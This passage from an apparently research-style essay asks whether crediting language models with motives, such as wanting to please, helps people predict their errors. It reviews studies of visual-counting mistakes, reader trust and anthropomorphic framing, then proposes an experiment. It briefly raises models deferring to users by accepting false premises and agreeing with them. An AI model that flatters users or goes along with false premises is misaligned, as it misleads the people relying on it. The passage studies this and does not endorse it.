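### What a motive predicts about these errors

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Most of them were errors about a position, direction or path, or errors in counting, and many answers were off by just one. (A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.)

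A wish to please or to hide ignorance applies equally to all four versions of a question, so neither motive can predict which version a model will get wrong. A wish to hide ignorance is at least consistent with the finding that only 4% of the wrong responses were refusals to give a definite answer.

Nobody could have predicted the effect of extra reasoning from either motive. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones. Perhaps the model's representation of the picture is already wrong when the reasoning starts, although Kelly and colleagues didn't look inside the models to check.

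In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Accepting a false premise could be deference to the user. Missing a changed detail looks more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Karpathy, when it recognised his name but didn't know his papers. Users can predict that kind of mistake without attributing a motive to the model, by being wary of altered versions of familiar riddles.

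### Judging an answer by its explanation

Readers have trouble spotting a model's errors even when they can read its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people, who each read 40 answers by a language model and estimated how likely each was to be correct. The table compares how well readers separated right answers from wrong ones, given the model's usual explanations, with how well the model's internal confidence did.

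| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to vary the length of their explanations and how sure they sounded. The longest explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, while the shortest replies had about nine and gave only the answer and a degree of certainty. Readers trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for the longest and 0.57 for the shortest). Because the instructions determined the length, it carried no information about whether an answer was right, though it might in ordinary use.

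Phrases such as "I am not sure" helped readers judge a model's accuracy when they matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the wording was unsure when confidence was low and sure when it was high. Readers' estimates were then closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because most readers lacked the knowledge to correct the model.

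Suspecting the models of bluffing wouldn't have helped these readers much. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate would have made them less overconfident but left the AUROC at about 0.59. To raise it, readers need a cue that differs between right and wrong answers.

### Changing how people think of the model

Another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments comes close to comparing mental and mechanical descriptions. It used two sets of mathematics questions. People got 78% of the first set and 23% of the second right, while ChatGPT got 66% of each. Participants assigned each of 60 questions to a person or the AI and saw the result, then chose a policy for 20 more questions, ten from each set. The best policy was to use people for the first set and the AI for the second.

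For 59 participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as taking actions. The other 58 used a "black box" with no humanlike features.

| Final policy | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| Best policy | 55% | 73% |

Using the AI for everything gives 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, and the best policy gives 14.4. The groups were small, and the difference in the second row was barely significant (p = 0.046). Participants only chose whom to rely on and didn't forecast particular errors.

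The experiment doesn't show which belief the presentation changed. Freire and colleagues distinguish the human-like features that designers build into a system from what users read into them, and a name might lead users to attribute wishes, human abilities or both to the AI. Here the assumption about abilities is the more likely cause. People who see the AI beat humans on hard questions, and who assume it finds the same questions hard or easy as humans do, will expect it to beat humans on easy ones too, whereas believing that it wants to please gives them no reason to expect this.

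People sometimes attribute human preferences to models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid 300 people for accurate predictions of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in economic problems, such as how much to bet or how much to give to a stranger. In every problem that participants had also answered themselves, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen, about as strongly as people do when predicting one another. Experience with AI made no difference to accuracy. Assuming that a model shares human preferences is closer to attributing a motive, but the problems had no right answers, so the study didn't measure how well people predict errors.

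Plain descriptions of a model's weaknesses can help people predict its failures without mentioning motives or mechanisms. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would rely on GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions. The participants then read descriptions of what it was good and bad at, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). Everybody read the descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The participants were also all doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

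The descriptions also misled people. Accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit, though it rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts.

This kind of teaching may get harder as models improve. Stringham and colleagues treated a type of problem as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three wrong. In a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. The newest models' failures on easy questions are even more scattered, since a model that gets one question wrong seldom gets closely related ones wrong too.

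The evidence is mainly against assuming that models find the same tasks easy or hard as people do. People predicted ChatGPT's performance on math problems from how hard the problems are for humans, but human difficulty did not predict its performance. They would make the same mistake if they trusted current models to count objects in a picture, which is easy for people. Attributing a motive may also make predictions worse, but none of these experiments varied what participants thought the model wanted. A search found no study that described the same model to some people by its motives and to others by its mechanisms and then scored their predictions of its errors, though one may exist.

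Such a study should vary the two assumptions separately. Participants could read one of four short texts about a current model, all stating the same facts, such as its tendency to agree with users and invent details about obscure people. Two texts would attribute these tendencies to a wish for approval, and two to training and internal signals. One text in each pair would include a warning that the model often fails at things people find easy. A fifth group would read nothing. Everyone would then estimate how likely the model is to get each of the same new questions wrong. The questions would include counting objects in pictures, hard calculations, obscure facts and questions in which the user states a false belief. The researchers would compare the groups' Brier scores with one another and with the score from always predicting the base rate.

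If the assumption about abilities is the main problem, the warning should improve forecasts by about the same amount whichever explanation comes with it. If attributing a motive is the problem, the two texts about approval should lead to worse forecasts with or without the warning. The researchers would also need to report results for each kind of question separately, because the texts about approval might improve forecasts where the user states a false belief and worsen them elsewhere, and an average would hide both effects.
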